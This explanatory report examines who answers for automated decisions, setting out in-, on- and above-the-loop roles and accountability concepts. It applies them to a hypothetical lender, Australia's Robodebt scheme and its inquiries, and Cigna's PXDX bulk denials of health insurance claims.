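# Who answers for automated decisions: human accountability above the loop and the gaps in AI governance frameworks

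## What it means to own an automated decision

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions that people once made one at a time, such as whether a bank lends, an insurer pays for a treatment, someone owes money to the state or a car brakes. Some of this software follows rules written by a programmer, but much of it now relies on artificial intelligence (AI), which derives its rules from data. Either way, people stay involved at two levels. Some deal with case decisions, which are the outcomes for a single person or event, such as a refused loan or a denied claim. Others make decisions above the loop, which set the terms for every case: whether to use the system, what goal to set for it, what threshold to use for a yes or no, who checks the results and when to stop it.

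In this report, the owner of an automated decision is a person named in advance who has the authority, information and resources to change or stop the system, and who must answer for its outcomes. Some laws and company rules require an owner or something close to one, while others assign responsibility only to the organisation. Telling them apart is easier if you know what the usual terms cover, because many mainly describe a person's position relative to the system rather than what that person can do.

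### In, on and above the loop

The image of a loop comes from engineering. A sensor measures the state of a machine, a controller calculates a response and an actuator carries it out. When an engineer extends that circuit to include a human operator, the operator is "in the loop". Writers on aviation, weapons and AI kept the image and used other prepositions, such as "above", to describe other human roles.

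A person in the loop must act before the decision in each case takes effect, like a doctor who reviews a program's suggested diagnoses and then settles on one. A person on the loop watches the system act by itself and can step in. A person above the loop sets the terms on which the system runs and reviews its results as a whole, perhaps without opening a single case file.

Nearly all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) said that keeping humans in the loop is the current default, and many expected a move to humans on the loop. One, discussing the energy industry, wanted to build confidence in a system and then "incrementally release the human". If this move happens, fewer people will handle individual cases, and more of the remaining human judgment will go into the system's settings.

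The position above the loop has no settled name or definition. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC, 2020) uses "over the loop" and "on the loop" interchangeably for a supervisor who can take control when something goes wrong and adjust parameters while the system runs, much as a driver changes a satnav route mid-trip. A training card for UK defence teams, *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, distinguishes the two. Someone over the loop has strategic oversight without fine control, and may have less information and less power to intervene than someone on it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) cites a taxonomy in which the person over the loop has power over the system's goals and constraints. Moving from on the loop to over it therefore means losing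 control in the training card's account and gaining it in the taxonomy's. Both accounts describe something real, because whoever sets the system's goals affects every case but sees almost none of them.

The related term "human-in-command" has a clearer history. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which advises the EU's institutions on behalf of employers, workers and other groups, adopted an opinion on AI on 31 May 2017. Its rapporteur, Catelijne Muller, explained in the EESC's press release, *Artificial Intelligence*, that people should have technical control of AI and also command "if, when and how AI is used in our daily lives". In March 2018, the European Commission announced an expert group on AI, which Muller welcomed as an answer to the Committee's requests, according to EU Reporter.

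The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) list human-in-command, human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop as three routes to human oversight. They describe human-in-command as the ability to oversee a system's overall activity, including its wider economic and social effects, and to decide when, how and whether to use it. That is close to what "above the loop" means here. The description also includes the power to override a decision, which may be why later authors have moved away from this meaning. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) defines human-in-command as ultimate authority over a system's objectives, but its example is a researcher who approves, changes or rejects an AI's safety predictions in a clinical trial, which the ordinary definitions would class as in the loop.

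People seldom say which loop they mean, which is part of the problem. The defence card uses the example of the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. A pilot finds a track on the radar, judges it hostile and fires. The missile then flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar, picks up the track and works out how to hit it. There is a human in the loop if the loop means the launch, but not if it means the guidance.

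Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, go further and doubt that a decision system has a loop. A robot's control circuit returns to where it began, whereas a decision about a person draws on many sources and does not routinely flow back to them. They argue that describing a human as in, on or next to the loop tells a reader very little about control. They call language that makes such a system look as good as possible "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing.

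### Gates and switches

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines the familiar labels "in the loop" and "on the loop" by a person's causal role instead of their position. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without their contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions without them by default, but they could intervene to prevent, change or override a decision or the process itself. Baum and Laux call the person in the loop a gate and the person on the loop a switch.

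The difference is easy to miss on the older scales that rank systems by how much authority the machine has. One well-known scale puts a computer that acts once a human approves at level 5, and a computer that acts unless a human vetoes within a set time at level 6. If the human doesn't respond, only the level 6 system acts.

Baum and Laux then sort the people on the loop by when they act. Some watch in real time and can stop a decision before it takes effect. Some review logs every day or every week and can correct only later decisions. Others act in advance by setting the limits within which the system may decide. For example, a car's emergency braking works too fast for anyone to step in, but a person who can adjust its sensitivity still has a say in when it brakes. Baum and Laux count this as control, and not just as design, only if the system is in operation, the setting concerns a particular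 use of it, and the person can look at the results and revise the setting.

Setting limits in advance and reviewing results afterwards together come close to the position above the loop. They leave out the decision to adopt a system, because the taxonomy covers only systems already in operation.

Under the taxonomy, someone can also be in the loop without overseeing anything. For Baum and Laux, an overseer is someone who is systematically prepared to monitor the system and in a position to intervene, so as to reduce its risks substantially. An employee who must click "approve" before each refusal goes out is a gate, since nothing happens without the click. An employee who clicks without looking takes part in every decision without overseeing any of them. Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, concerns decisions "based solely on automated processing", and this wording may exclude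 decisions that pass through such a gate. Article 14 of the EU AI Act instead calls for effective oversight.

Careful reviewers have limits too. Wilson and colleagues cite an analysis of more than a hundred studies, which found that people and AI working together did significantly worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision tasks, and where the AI was better than the person, adding the person lowered the result. The finding weakens the assumption that a reviewer makes a system safe, though reviewers can still be useful, because a pair can beat the human alone even when it does worse than the AI. The legal scholar Ben Green, whom Wilson and colleagues quote, concludes more harshly that rules requiring human oversight give government agencies a way to adopt flawed algorithms and then avoid answering for the harm.

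Gate, switch and overseer are roles, and one person can hold several. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe a radiologist who overrides a wrong output and also reports the pattern of errors to the people who oversee the system as a whole. This is efficient, but one person has to judge a process they are busy running. Where that cannot be avoided, Baum and Laux suggest assigning a second, independent person to review the aggregate results.

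### Accountability, responsibility, liability and oversight

Oversight is something a person does to a system, while accountability is a relationship between people or between institutions. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor is obliged to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a superior, a journalist, a parliament, a court or an audit office. Consequences range from fines and dismissal to a ruined reputation, and they can come from outside the forum. For example, an ombudsman usually cannot enforce anything, but a parliament that reads the ombudsman's findings can put pressure on a minister. For Bovens, the possibility of consequences, even if none follow, separates being held to account from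 merely handing over information.

This definition excludes transparency and consultation, which sometimes pass for accountability. It helps when a lender publishes its scoring method, but publication does not oblige anyone in particular to examine the method or question the lender about it. Customers who are consulted beforehand contribute to a decision rather than judge it. Bovens, in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, makes a related distinction between accountability as a virtue (a quality we praise in an official or organisation) and accountability as a mechanism (an arrangement through which a forum can call an actor to account). A company that calls itself accountable is usually claiming the virtue, although only the mechanism can be checked.

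Requiring an automated decision to have an owner is stricter than requiring accountability as Bovens defines it, for two reasons. First, an owner has to be in place before anything goes wrong, whereas accountability basically takes place after the fact, as *An Interactionist View of Accountability* puts it, even where policy-makers plan for it. Second, Bovens's actor can be an organisation. A bank that answers fully to its regulator satisfies every part of the definition, even if nobody inside the bank can say who chose the cut-off score.

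Responsibility is the loosest of the four words. Forward-looking responsibility is a role's duty to guard against harm, such as a driver's duty to guard against collisions. Backward-looking responsibility applies once harm has happened. Baum and colleagues argue that for AI agents, systems that pursue a goal by taking actions, backward-looking responsibility should take the form of "strict moral answerability". The person who set the agent's terms owes others the reasons for those terms, even if that person was not at fault and deserves no blame, because they had an earlier chance to take precautions.

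The running example is the head of a research group who lets an agent handle her correspondence. The agent declines meetings, each time for a sensible reason, but over a week the refusals fall mostly on students who need supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. Even though each refusal was reasonable, she still owes the students an account of the priorities she gave the agent and of whether she checked how it applied them.

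In the example, the same person sets the terms, inspects the results and revises the terms, whereas in a bank different departments do those jobs and the software may come from an outside supplier. Baum and colleagues accept that several parties can hold obligations at once, and regard this overlap as a tractable problem that is preferable to a gap in responsibility. That may be right as moral philosophy, but when several people share the duty, a refused borrower can find it as hard to get answers as if nobody held it.

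Liability is a legal duty to pay or face punishment. Muller, quoted in Agence Europe's *EESC says EU has something to say on artificial intelligence*, rejected criminal liability for machines because "there will always be a natural person to pursue". This is a persuasive reason not to prosecute software, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will find that person, since a court can fine a company without asking who in it decided what.

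### The decisions above the loop

Six decisions recur in almost any automated system.

- Adopting it. PDPC advises organisations to settle what they want from AI before deployment and weigh that against the risks. One of its examples is the ride-hailing company Grab, whose software makes over 5,000 trip allocations a minute with no human in the loop, because no person could keep up and a poor match does little harm. The absence of a reviewer was itself somebody's decision.
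- Setting its goal. A lender's model can aim at the fewest defaults or at the most profit, and the two will not favour the same applicants.
- Setting thresholds. Suade Labs, which sells software for regulatory reporting, generally tuned its model to prefer false alarms to missed problems, then learned that some users wanted the reverse. PDPC presents the tuning as an over-the-loop task, even though people stay in the loop for the results.
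- Staffing the reviewers. Someone decides how many there are, how long they get for each file, what they can see and whether an override sticks. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, notes that review by professional users alone has repeatedly failed to prevent bias, so that choices further upstream matter as well.
- Accepting the remaining risk. Baum and Laux point out that there is no ground truth for "safe enough". A person has to pick a level and defend it. Where people cannot properly oversee an agent in a high-risk use, Baum and colleagues would put off deployment.
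- Stopping it. This covers the power to switch the system off and also the triggers, fixed in advance, that hand control back to a human, such as high uncertainty or a drift in the pattern of results.

Changing the cut-off for an automated decision can affect many more people than reviewing individual cases does. A hypothetical lender receives 10,000 loan applications a month. Software scores each one and approves those at or above a cut-off. Before the answers go out, reviewers check a random 400 applications and reverse 3% of the decisions, or 12. One manager then raises the cut-off, and 600 applicants who would have been approved are rejected.

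The manager has changed fifty times as many outcomes as the reviewers, and will keep doing so every month until somebody moves the cut-off back. The reviewers won't catch much of this. A random 4% sample should contain about 24 of those 600 applicants, and at the usual reversal rate fewer than one of them would get the loan. Reviewers may well be more generous to people who just missed the cut-off, but even if they reversed all 24 refusals, the other 576 would stand. They also have little reason to reverse any, since each refusal is correct under the new cut-off.

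The 12 reversals correct what a reviewer took to be mistakes, while the 600 refusals follow from a policy. That policy may have been sensible, for example if defaults were rising, and the figures do not show that the manager was wrong. But a reviewer cannot give a refused applicant a useful explanation, because the reviewers did not choose the policy and may not have heard about it. The lender can still say that humans review its lending, although they review only 4% of it.

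The cut-off also turns a prediction (the credit score) into a decision (yes or no). Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, insist on separating prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. The law, however, can place the decision earlier. In the *SCHUFA* case, as Baum and Laux note, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision.

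### Four tests of ownership

Whether a system had an owner is a question of fact, and four tests help to answer it.

1. Was the person named beforehand? The evidence is a policy, a register or a job description dated before the harm. A name that an inquiry pieces together afterwards does not count. PDPC comes near this test when it calls it ideal for a deployed model to have an "internal departmental owner" who decides which models to deploy.
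2. Could the person change or stop the system? This takes formal authority and also the budget and staff to use it. A person who has the name without the power risks becoming what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for a system over which they had little control.
3. Did the person receive the information needed? Reversal rates, complaints and error counts have to arrive, and in a form someone can use. Baum and colleagues give the example of a million machine-readable justifications that no human can read, which would fail however accurate each one was.
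4. Did the person have to answer to someone? This is Bovens's forum, applied to an individual: a body that could ask questions, judge the answers and bring about consequences.

On the facts given, the lender's manager passes only the second test, and only in part, by having changed the cut-off. Suppose a written policy had made that manager the owner of the scoring system, with power to suspend it and monthly figures on refusals, defaults and complaints. Suppose it had also let a risk committee demand the manager's reasons and take away their control of the cut-off. The 600 refusals would then have an owner, but they would not if the policy had instead named the head of the review team, who cannot change the cut-off.

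## Robodebt: an unlawful automated scheme and the search for who decided

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used software to claim back welfare payments from hundreds of thousands of people, often without adequate proof that they owed anything. Services Australia lists four official names for the scheme, but most Australians know it as Robodebt. As with the hypothetical lender's cut-off, one rule decided a very large number of cases. The rule was unlawful, and government lawyers had raised the problem before the scheme began.

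A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported on the scheme in July 2023. According to its overview, reproduced in Barnold Law's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), the government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled A$1.751 billion in debts.

### How averaging created debts

Australians on income support report their earnings every fortnight, and the Social Security Act 1991 bases each payment on what they earned in that fortnight. The tax office has only the total an employer paid someone over a period, often the whole financial year. Robodebt compared the two records. If they differed and the person did not explain why, the software divided the employer's total evenly over the fortnights in the period and treated each share as that fortnight's income.

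Suppose someone earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, has no work in the other 13, and claims benefits only while out of work. They truthfully report zero earnings for each fortnight on benefits. Their employer reports A$26,000 for the year, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. That average looks like A$13,000 of undeclared income when compared with the 13 reports of zero.

The debt would be smaller than that, because it covers only the benefits the person was supposedly not entitled to. Suppose, using invented figures, that the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200. An income of A$1,000 a fortnight would reduce the benefit by A$400, so over 13 fortnights the software would calculate an overpayment of A$5,200. The scheme's 10% penalty would bring the demand to A$5,720, even though the person owes nothing.

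Averaging also halves this person's income in the 13 working fortnights, but they gain nothing from that because they received no benefits then. If they had worked 13 fortnights in a row and the employer had reported exactly that period, the average would have been A$2,000 while they worked and zero afterwards, and no debt would have appeared, but employers only had to state the financial year.

### The checks that disappeared

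The Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid benefits, had compared its records with tax data for years. It used to review about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to supply detailed pay records. Officers averaged a person's income only in limited circumstances, often with the person's agreement.

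Under Robodebt, a discrepancy could become a debt without a person reviewing it. When the online version went national in September 2016, the Department of Human Services began sending 20,000 notices a week, roughly as many as the files it had previously reviewed in a year. The Royal Commission found "no meaningful human intervention" in how this version calculated debts and notified people of them, as quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023).

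The scheme left recipients to do the checking, and they had to disprove the tax figure or accept the debt. Some needed payslips from five years earlier, although DHS's website had told people to keep them for six months. Some of their employers had gone out of business. DHS staff left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. Many letters went to old addresses.

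Only about 40% of people made contact in the 2015 pilots, so officials had reason to expect that most cases would end in an averaged debt. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 recipients, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system, had debts based on averaging. Replying did not always protect people. Some logged on and correctly confirmed the annual total, without any warning that the software would then average it.

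Having a person in the loop would not by itself have made Robodebt lawful. DHS also ran a manual version in 2015, in which staff handled the cases and still relied on the tax data to raise a debt when nobody replied. An officer with the old powers and enough time would have caught many of the wrong debts, and a common reading of the affair is that it needed a person in the loop. The lawyer Raymond Sun, quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, calls this basically the key message of the Royal Commission's report. But an officer who carefully applies an unlawful rule still raises an unlawful debt, so the more important question is who chose the rule.

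### From proposal to Cabinet

Responsibility was split between DHS, which would run the scheme, and the Department of Social Services (DSS), which handled welfare policy and the legislation behind it. Each department had its own minister and its own secretary, the most senior official in an Australian department.

In late 2014 DSS's in-house lawyers advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. According to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful Robodebt Royal Commission findings*, DSS pressed DHS about the need for new legislation throughout January and February 2015, and in a brief of 16 January DHS alerted the human services minister, Marise Payne, that it might be needed. In February DHS sent a minute to Payne and to Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister. James Cook University's *Justice for Robodebt* shows that the minute included DSS's advice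 that the initiative would need legislative change. Morrison signed it on 20 February, agreeing that the departments should develop the proposal and work on the changes to policy and law.

New legislation would have been hard to get through parliament because it would have had to change the terms of people's benefits years after they had received them. Within two weeks the issue was gone from the paperwork. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) traces this to Mark Withnell, a DHS general manager. On 27 February he told two DSS officials that a revised proposal would not involve averaging. He then deleted the reference to averaging from the draft and added a statement that the method of assessing income would stay the same. By 3 March the draft stated that the scheme needed no legislation.

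However, DHS still planned 866,857 reviews, and the expected savings from them had fallen only from A$1.2 billion to A$1.1 billion. The Royal Commission therefore did not find it credible that anyone closely involved could have believed the proposal no longer used averaging. The Cabinet committee that approves spending accepted the proposal on 25 March.

The two inquiries disagree about Morrison. The Royal Commission reasoned that he had learned in February that the law had to change, received a proposal in March stating that it did not, and should have asked why. The National Anti-Corruption Commission did not think he was at fault. It reasoned that departments often changed their positions while drafting, and ministers took a secretary's signature on the final version as a guarantee that the issues were resolved. The proposal was one of 51 in the same budget submission, and committee members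 worked mostly from the finance department's summaries. Even if he had asked, the reply would probably have reassured him, because the DSS officials handling the proposal had by then come to believe that no legislation was needed. Morrison welcomed the anti-corruption commission's findings in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (Morrison, 2026).

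Part of the disagreement is about which question to ask. The anti-corruption commission was looking for personal dishonesty or bad faith, and it accepted that under the convention of ministerial responsibility a minister answers to Cabinet for a department's failings regardless of fault. That convention resembles the strict answerability that Baum and colleagues propose for people who deploy AI agents. So Morrison could be answerable for the scheme without being corrupt. But the commission's defence of him also reflects poorly on how Cabinet worked. If a busy minister could not be expected to notice that the legal advice had reversed, the people with authority to approve the scheme were relying entirely on officials to tell them what was in it, and one of those officials had removed the most important part.

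### Warnings from 2017 to 2019

By January 2017 the Australian media were running many stories about demonstrably wrong debts. Some people had first heard of their debts from a debt collector, and the media also reported a young man's suicide. The Royal Commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at that point. The Department of Human Services paused it to fix some of the problems, then resumed it.

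The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, had opened an inquiry and asked about the scheme's legal basis. DSS first supplied a new in-house opinion, which supported averaging "as a last resort" but cited no statute or case. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, senior DSS officials handed over the 2014 opinion and falsely said that DHS had since changed the process to address its concern. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the system raised accurate debts.

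As a later paper by the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office shows, "accurate" here meant accurate "based on the information which is available to DHS at the time". By that standard, the A$5,200 debt in the example above is also accurate, since DHS had only the annual total. Ministers nevertheless cited the Ombudsman's report for years as proof that the scheme was lawful.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission held Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at DSS, responsible for misleading the Ombudsman. In 2015 Wilson had accepted DHS's assurance that it would not use averaging, and she later found out that it had. She backed DHS's position instead of telling the Ombudsman this, which would have exposed the problem and her own failure to check.

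DHS had hired the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) to help fix the scheme, and paid for a critical report that it never collected. The minister had already seen the same criticisms in a slide presentation, which was probably protected from public release as a Cabinet document. A separate report could have leaked or been released under a freedom of information request. The Royal Commission blamed the DHS secretary, Kathryn Campbell, for stopping the report. The anti-corruption commission thought it more likely that Malisa Golightly, a senior DHS official who ran the contract, had stopped it without Campbell. Golightly had died before the inquiries and could not give her account, so this finding rests largely on inference.

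Some recipients took their cases to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal and won, because its members held that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The tribunal could correct only the debt in front of it. DHS complied with each order but kept averaging other recipients' income, and it did not refer the decisions to DSS for a possible appeal. Few outsiders could see the pattern in these rulings because the tribunal did not publish decisions at this level.

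In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz told DSS in a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible. Nobody had the opinion finalised or acted on it. In March 2019, during a Federal Court case brought by a recipient named Masterton, government lawyers told DHS that it had no statutory basis for treating averaged income as real income. DHS recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling, but it also agreed to seek advice from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior adviser on such legal questions. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that averaged data could not prove a debt without further evidence, such as evidence of steady earnings over exactly the dates the employer had reported. In November the government stopped raising debts based on averaging alone and settled a second case, Amato.

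Several people could have stopped the scheme sooner. The ministers could have refused to approve it or ended it later, and the DHS secretary could have suspended it, as the 2017 pause shows. DSS could have insisted on its own legal advice. The Ombudsman and the tribunal members, who were independent of the departments, had much less power over the scheme as a whole.

### What the state paid and what officials faced

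Recipients began a class action in November 2019, and the government settled it a year later for A$112 million on top of the refunds. In September 2025, after new evidence from the Royal Commission had led to an appeal, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. The two settlements total A$587 million, excluding the cost of administering the second. This total also leaves out the refunds, because they returned money that the state had no right to. The claims were against the Commonwealth, so the compensation came from public funds.

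The consequences for individuals were much smaller. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission, which oversees the service's code of conduct, found that 12 current and former officials had breached the code a total of 97 times. It named two of them, Campbell and her successor as DHS secretary, Renée Leon. Officials still in the service faced penalties such as demotions, fines and reprimands. Those who had left could not be punished this way, which is why the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended allowing formal disciplinary declarations against former staff and agency heads.

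The Royal Commission had also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) in a sealed chapter. In April 2024, the NACC decided to take no action. Curtis reported in *National Anti-Corruption Commission drops investigation into six robodebt bureaucrats* that one reason was that the NACC could not impose sanctions. After complaints, an inspector found that the head of the NACC had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six. Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge, reconsidered the referrals and decided they needed investigating. The results of the investigation came out on 11 March 2026.

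| Person and role at the time | What the Royal Commission referred | Finding in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell, general manager, DHS | Misleading Cabinet proposal, 2015 | Serious corrupt conduct |
| Serena Wilson, deputy secretary, DSS | Misleading the Ombudsman, 2017 | Serious corrupt conduct |
| Catherine Halbert, senior official, DSS | Misleading the Ombudsman, 2017 | No corrupt conduct |
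| Annette Musolino, chief counsel, DHS | Withholding legal advice in 2017 and overstating the case for averaging in 2018 | No corrupt conduct |
| Kathryn Campbell, secretary, DHS | Misleading Cabinet, and keeping legal problems from the Ombudsman | No corrupt conduct |
| Scott Morrison, social services minister | Allowing Cabinet to be misled, 2015 | No corrupt conduct |

Withnell and Wilson had both retired from the public service. The National Anti-Corruption Commission did not refer either of them for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. It had obtained key admissions during its own investigation, but prosecutors cannot use those in a criminal trial. In Bovens's terms, the forum received explanations more than eight years after the events and could impose few consequences. In *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford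 report*, Rowland, Gallagher and Plibersek described the investigations that followed the Royal Commission as complete.

When Justice Bernard Murphy approved the class action settlement in 2021, he thought that ministers and senior officials should have known averaging was unreliable, but that proving they knew it was unlawful was "quite another thing". Holding someone accountable could be easier if one official were named in advance as responsible for establishing that the scheme was lawful. An inquiry could then ask what that official did to find out, without having to prove what anyone knew.

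### Would a named official have stopped it?

The reform that most directly addresses the original failure applies to budget proposals and does not mention automation. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that every new policy proposal state whether it needs a change in the law and whether the government's own law office agrees with any legal advice on this point, and that the advice go to Cabinet ministers with the proposal. The government had put these rules in place by February 2026. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, competent independent advice would very likely have prevented approval of the scheme without new legislation. This seems right, provided officials describe the scheme honestly to the lawyers.

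Progress on automation itself has been slower. The Royal Commission also asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. The government accepted these and its other numbered recommendations, at least in principle, but in April 2026 an opinion piece in The New Daily (2026) complained that nothing had changed. The legal scholar Terry Carney is more positive about the reforms as a whole. Carney is a former tribunal member whose criticism of averaging helped prompt the 2018 legal opinion. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, by Carney, argues that the reforms improve protection of individual rights but do little about the structural causes.

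Australia does have a policy on the responsible use of AI in government, issued by its Digital Transformation Agency. The second version took effect in December 2025 and creates two roles. An accountable official makes sure their agency follows the policy. The agency can split this role between several people or give it to the chair of a committee. An accountable use case owner is responsible for a particular use of AI within the policy's scope. The agency must record such uses in an internal register and assess their impact. The use case owner is much closer to an owner in this report's sense, because the role is tied to a system and exists before anything goes wrong.

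The policy would probably not have applied to Robodebt. It defines AI as a system that infers from its inputs how to produce an output, whereas Robodebt followed fixed rules to divide a total by a number of fortnights. Sun, the lawyer quoted above, says Robodebt "was not technically an AI system". An agency could build the same scheme today without having to name a use case owner under the policy.

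If the policy had applied, the obvious owner in 2015 would have been Withnell, who ran the relevant branch and hid the averaging. He gave up that branch in early 2016, months before the national launch, so a second owner would have inherited a scheme that Cabinet had approved on a false description. Naming the owner in the register would have helped later investigators more than recipients, unless someone independent had also checked what the owner wrote.

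Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019, while Robodebt was still running. It has a wider scope, covering technology that assists or replaces a human decision-maker's judgment, including systems based on fixed rules. It assigns its duties to the assistant deputy minister in charge of the program, or to another official named by the department's head. An assistant deputy minister is two steps below the minister, equivalent to a deputy secretary in Australia.

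That official must complete an algorithmic impact assessment, a questionnaire that places the system on one of four levels, and publish the results before the system is used. The official must also consult the department's lawyers from the concept stage, give people a meaningful explanation of decisions and tell them how to bring a challenge. At the two highest levels, a human must make the final decision. Third-level systems need approval from the head of the department, and fourth-level systems from the Treasury Board, the Cabinet committee that oversees government administration.

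Some of these duties would have made Robodebt harder to run. Its debt notices did not explain how the debt was calculated, and a clear explanation would have revealed the averaging to every recipient. The rank of the responsible official would have made less difference, since Wilson already held the equivalent rank at DSS when she misled the Ombudsman. Both departments had lawyers, and those at DSS had identified the flaw in 2014. Requiring a human to make the final decision would not have been enough either, because the manual version of the scheme had the same legal defect.

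The publication requirement is the most likely to have changed the outcome, because it does not depend on colleagues or ministers asking the right question. If DHS had disclosed in 2015 that it would average annual income, welfare groups and lawyers such as Carney could have objected before the first 20,000 letters went out. But the department would still have filled in the assessment itself, and an official willing to delete mention of averaging from a Cabinet proposal might have left it out of the assessment too.

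## Health insurance denials signed by doctors in seconds

Robodebt raised debts that no official had reviewed. At Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, a doctor signed each denial that the software proposed, but so quickly that the signature did little to protect patients. Many states legally require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds, and regulators expect that doctor to examine the patient's records. In 2023 ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, reported with The Capitol Forum that Cigna's doctors were rejecting claims in batches without opening the files.

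### Fifty claims in ten seconds

Cigna called the system PXDX, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Alan Muney, a former paediatrician brought in to find savings, worked with his team to list the tests and procedures that Cigna would accept for particular illnesses. Software compared claims with the list and marked the mismatches for denial. The marked claims went to medical directors, the doctors an insurer employs to review claims, who signed off on the denials electronically. "We literally click and submit," said one former Cigna doctor, who put the pace at 50 claims in ten seconds. Like Robodebt, PXDX applied fixed rules and did not need AI.

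Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Five minutes per claim, a short time to review an unfamiliar medical record, would have taken 25,000 hours. That is two months of work for about 78 doctors, each spending 40 hours a week on nothing else. At five minutes per claim, 100 hours would have covered 1,200 claims, or 0.4% of the total.

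A few doctors also handled a large share of the denials. A company spreadsheet showed one medical director with 121,000 denials in the first two months of 2022, another with more than 80,000 and a third with more than 63,000. Spending five minutes on each denial would have taken the first doctor about five years of full-time work. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared their PXDX cases.

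The savings depended on nobody reading the files, so a more conscientious doctor could not have fixed this. Normally a nurse screens a claim and a medical director then reviews it, which former executives said can cost a few hundred dollars per denial. The tests on the PXDX list typically cost a few hundred dollars too, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay for many of them than to contest the claims. At a hypothetical $200 per review, 300,000 proper reviews would have cost $60 million. Muney told ProPublica that manual review would be an "administrative hassle" and would mean hiring many more medical directors.

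A single decision above the loop could lead to thousands of denials. In 2014, Cigna was paying every claim for an autonomic nervous system test that can reveal nerve damage from diabetes. Company officials estimated that adding the test to the list would lead to more than 17,800 extra denials a year and save roughly $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. Cigna added it, although the officials had acknowledged in their presentation that this would create "a negative customer experience".

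The only name patients saw on the denial letter was the medical director's. That doctor had not drawn up the list or decided how many colleagues would share the work. A former official who helped conceive the program said his group thought it might be in a legal grey zone and sent it to Cigna's lawyers, who approved it. Reporters found the people who made those choices fairly easily ten years later, but patients who received the letters had no way to question them.

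Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings. It also said it was "incorrect" to describe PXDX as letting doctors reject claims without examining them, but declined to explain further. Cigna pointed out that these reviews take place after treatment, so a denial determines who pays and does not withhold care. However, a patient who has just paid $350 for a blood test may hesitate to get another. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who was not involved in PXDX, doubted that the system was meant to speed up payment, since the company had been paying these claims before.

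Muney defended the list by saying it only identified claims Cigna already had the right to deny. If that were always true, opening the file would add cost without changing the decision, and a rule with no exceptions may not need a doctor. Medicare, the federal health programme mainly for older people, automatically blocks payment for wrongly coded claims, but it does not use that system to reject claims on medical grounds, where the answer can depend on the patient.

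Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, was one such patient. A $350 blood test confirmed his doctor's suspicion that he lacked vitamin D, but Cigna refused to pay for it, saying it was not "medically necessary". When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which would have been hard to document without a test. An outside doctor then reviewed the record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. Speed was not the only problem, since the second doctor had apparently consulted the records and still reached the wrong answer.

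Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PXDX denial. In May 2023 Cathy McMorris Rodgers, then chair of the House committee responsible for health insurance, wrote to the company about the system. ProPublica reported that her letter cited figures for prior authorizations, which are requests for approval before treatment, showing that about 80% of appealed denials were overturned. That rate may not apply to PXDX, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. But if even a modest share of the 95% not expected to appeal had a good case, Cigna kept a lot of money that it owed.

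Two Cigna members in California sued the company that summer. According to The Hospitalist, they argued that Cigna had broken a state rule requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review of each claim. In March 2025 a federal judge allowed part of the case to go ahead.

### UnitedHealth's one per cent target

Muney said he had helped build a similar system for bulk denials at an earlier employer, UnitedHealthcare. The company told ProPublica that its decisions were fast and complied with the law, but did not directly address whether it had such a system. Its parent, UnitedHealth Group, now faces a lawsuit over a different tool, nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, for example in a rehabilitation centre.

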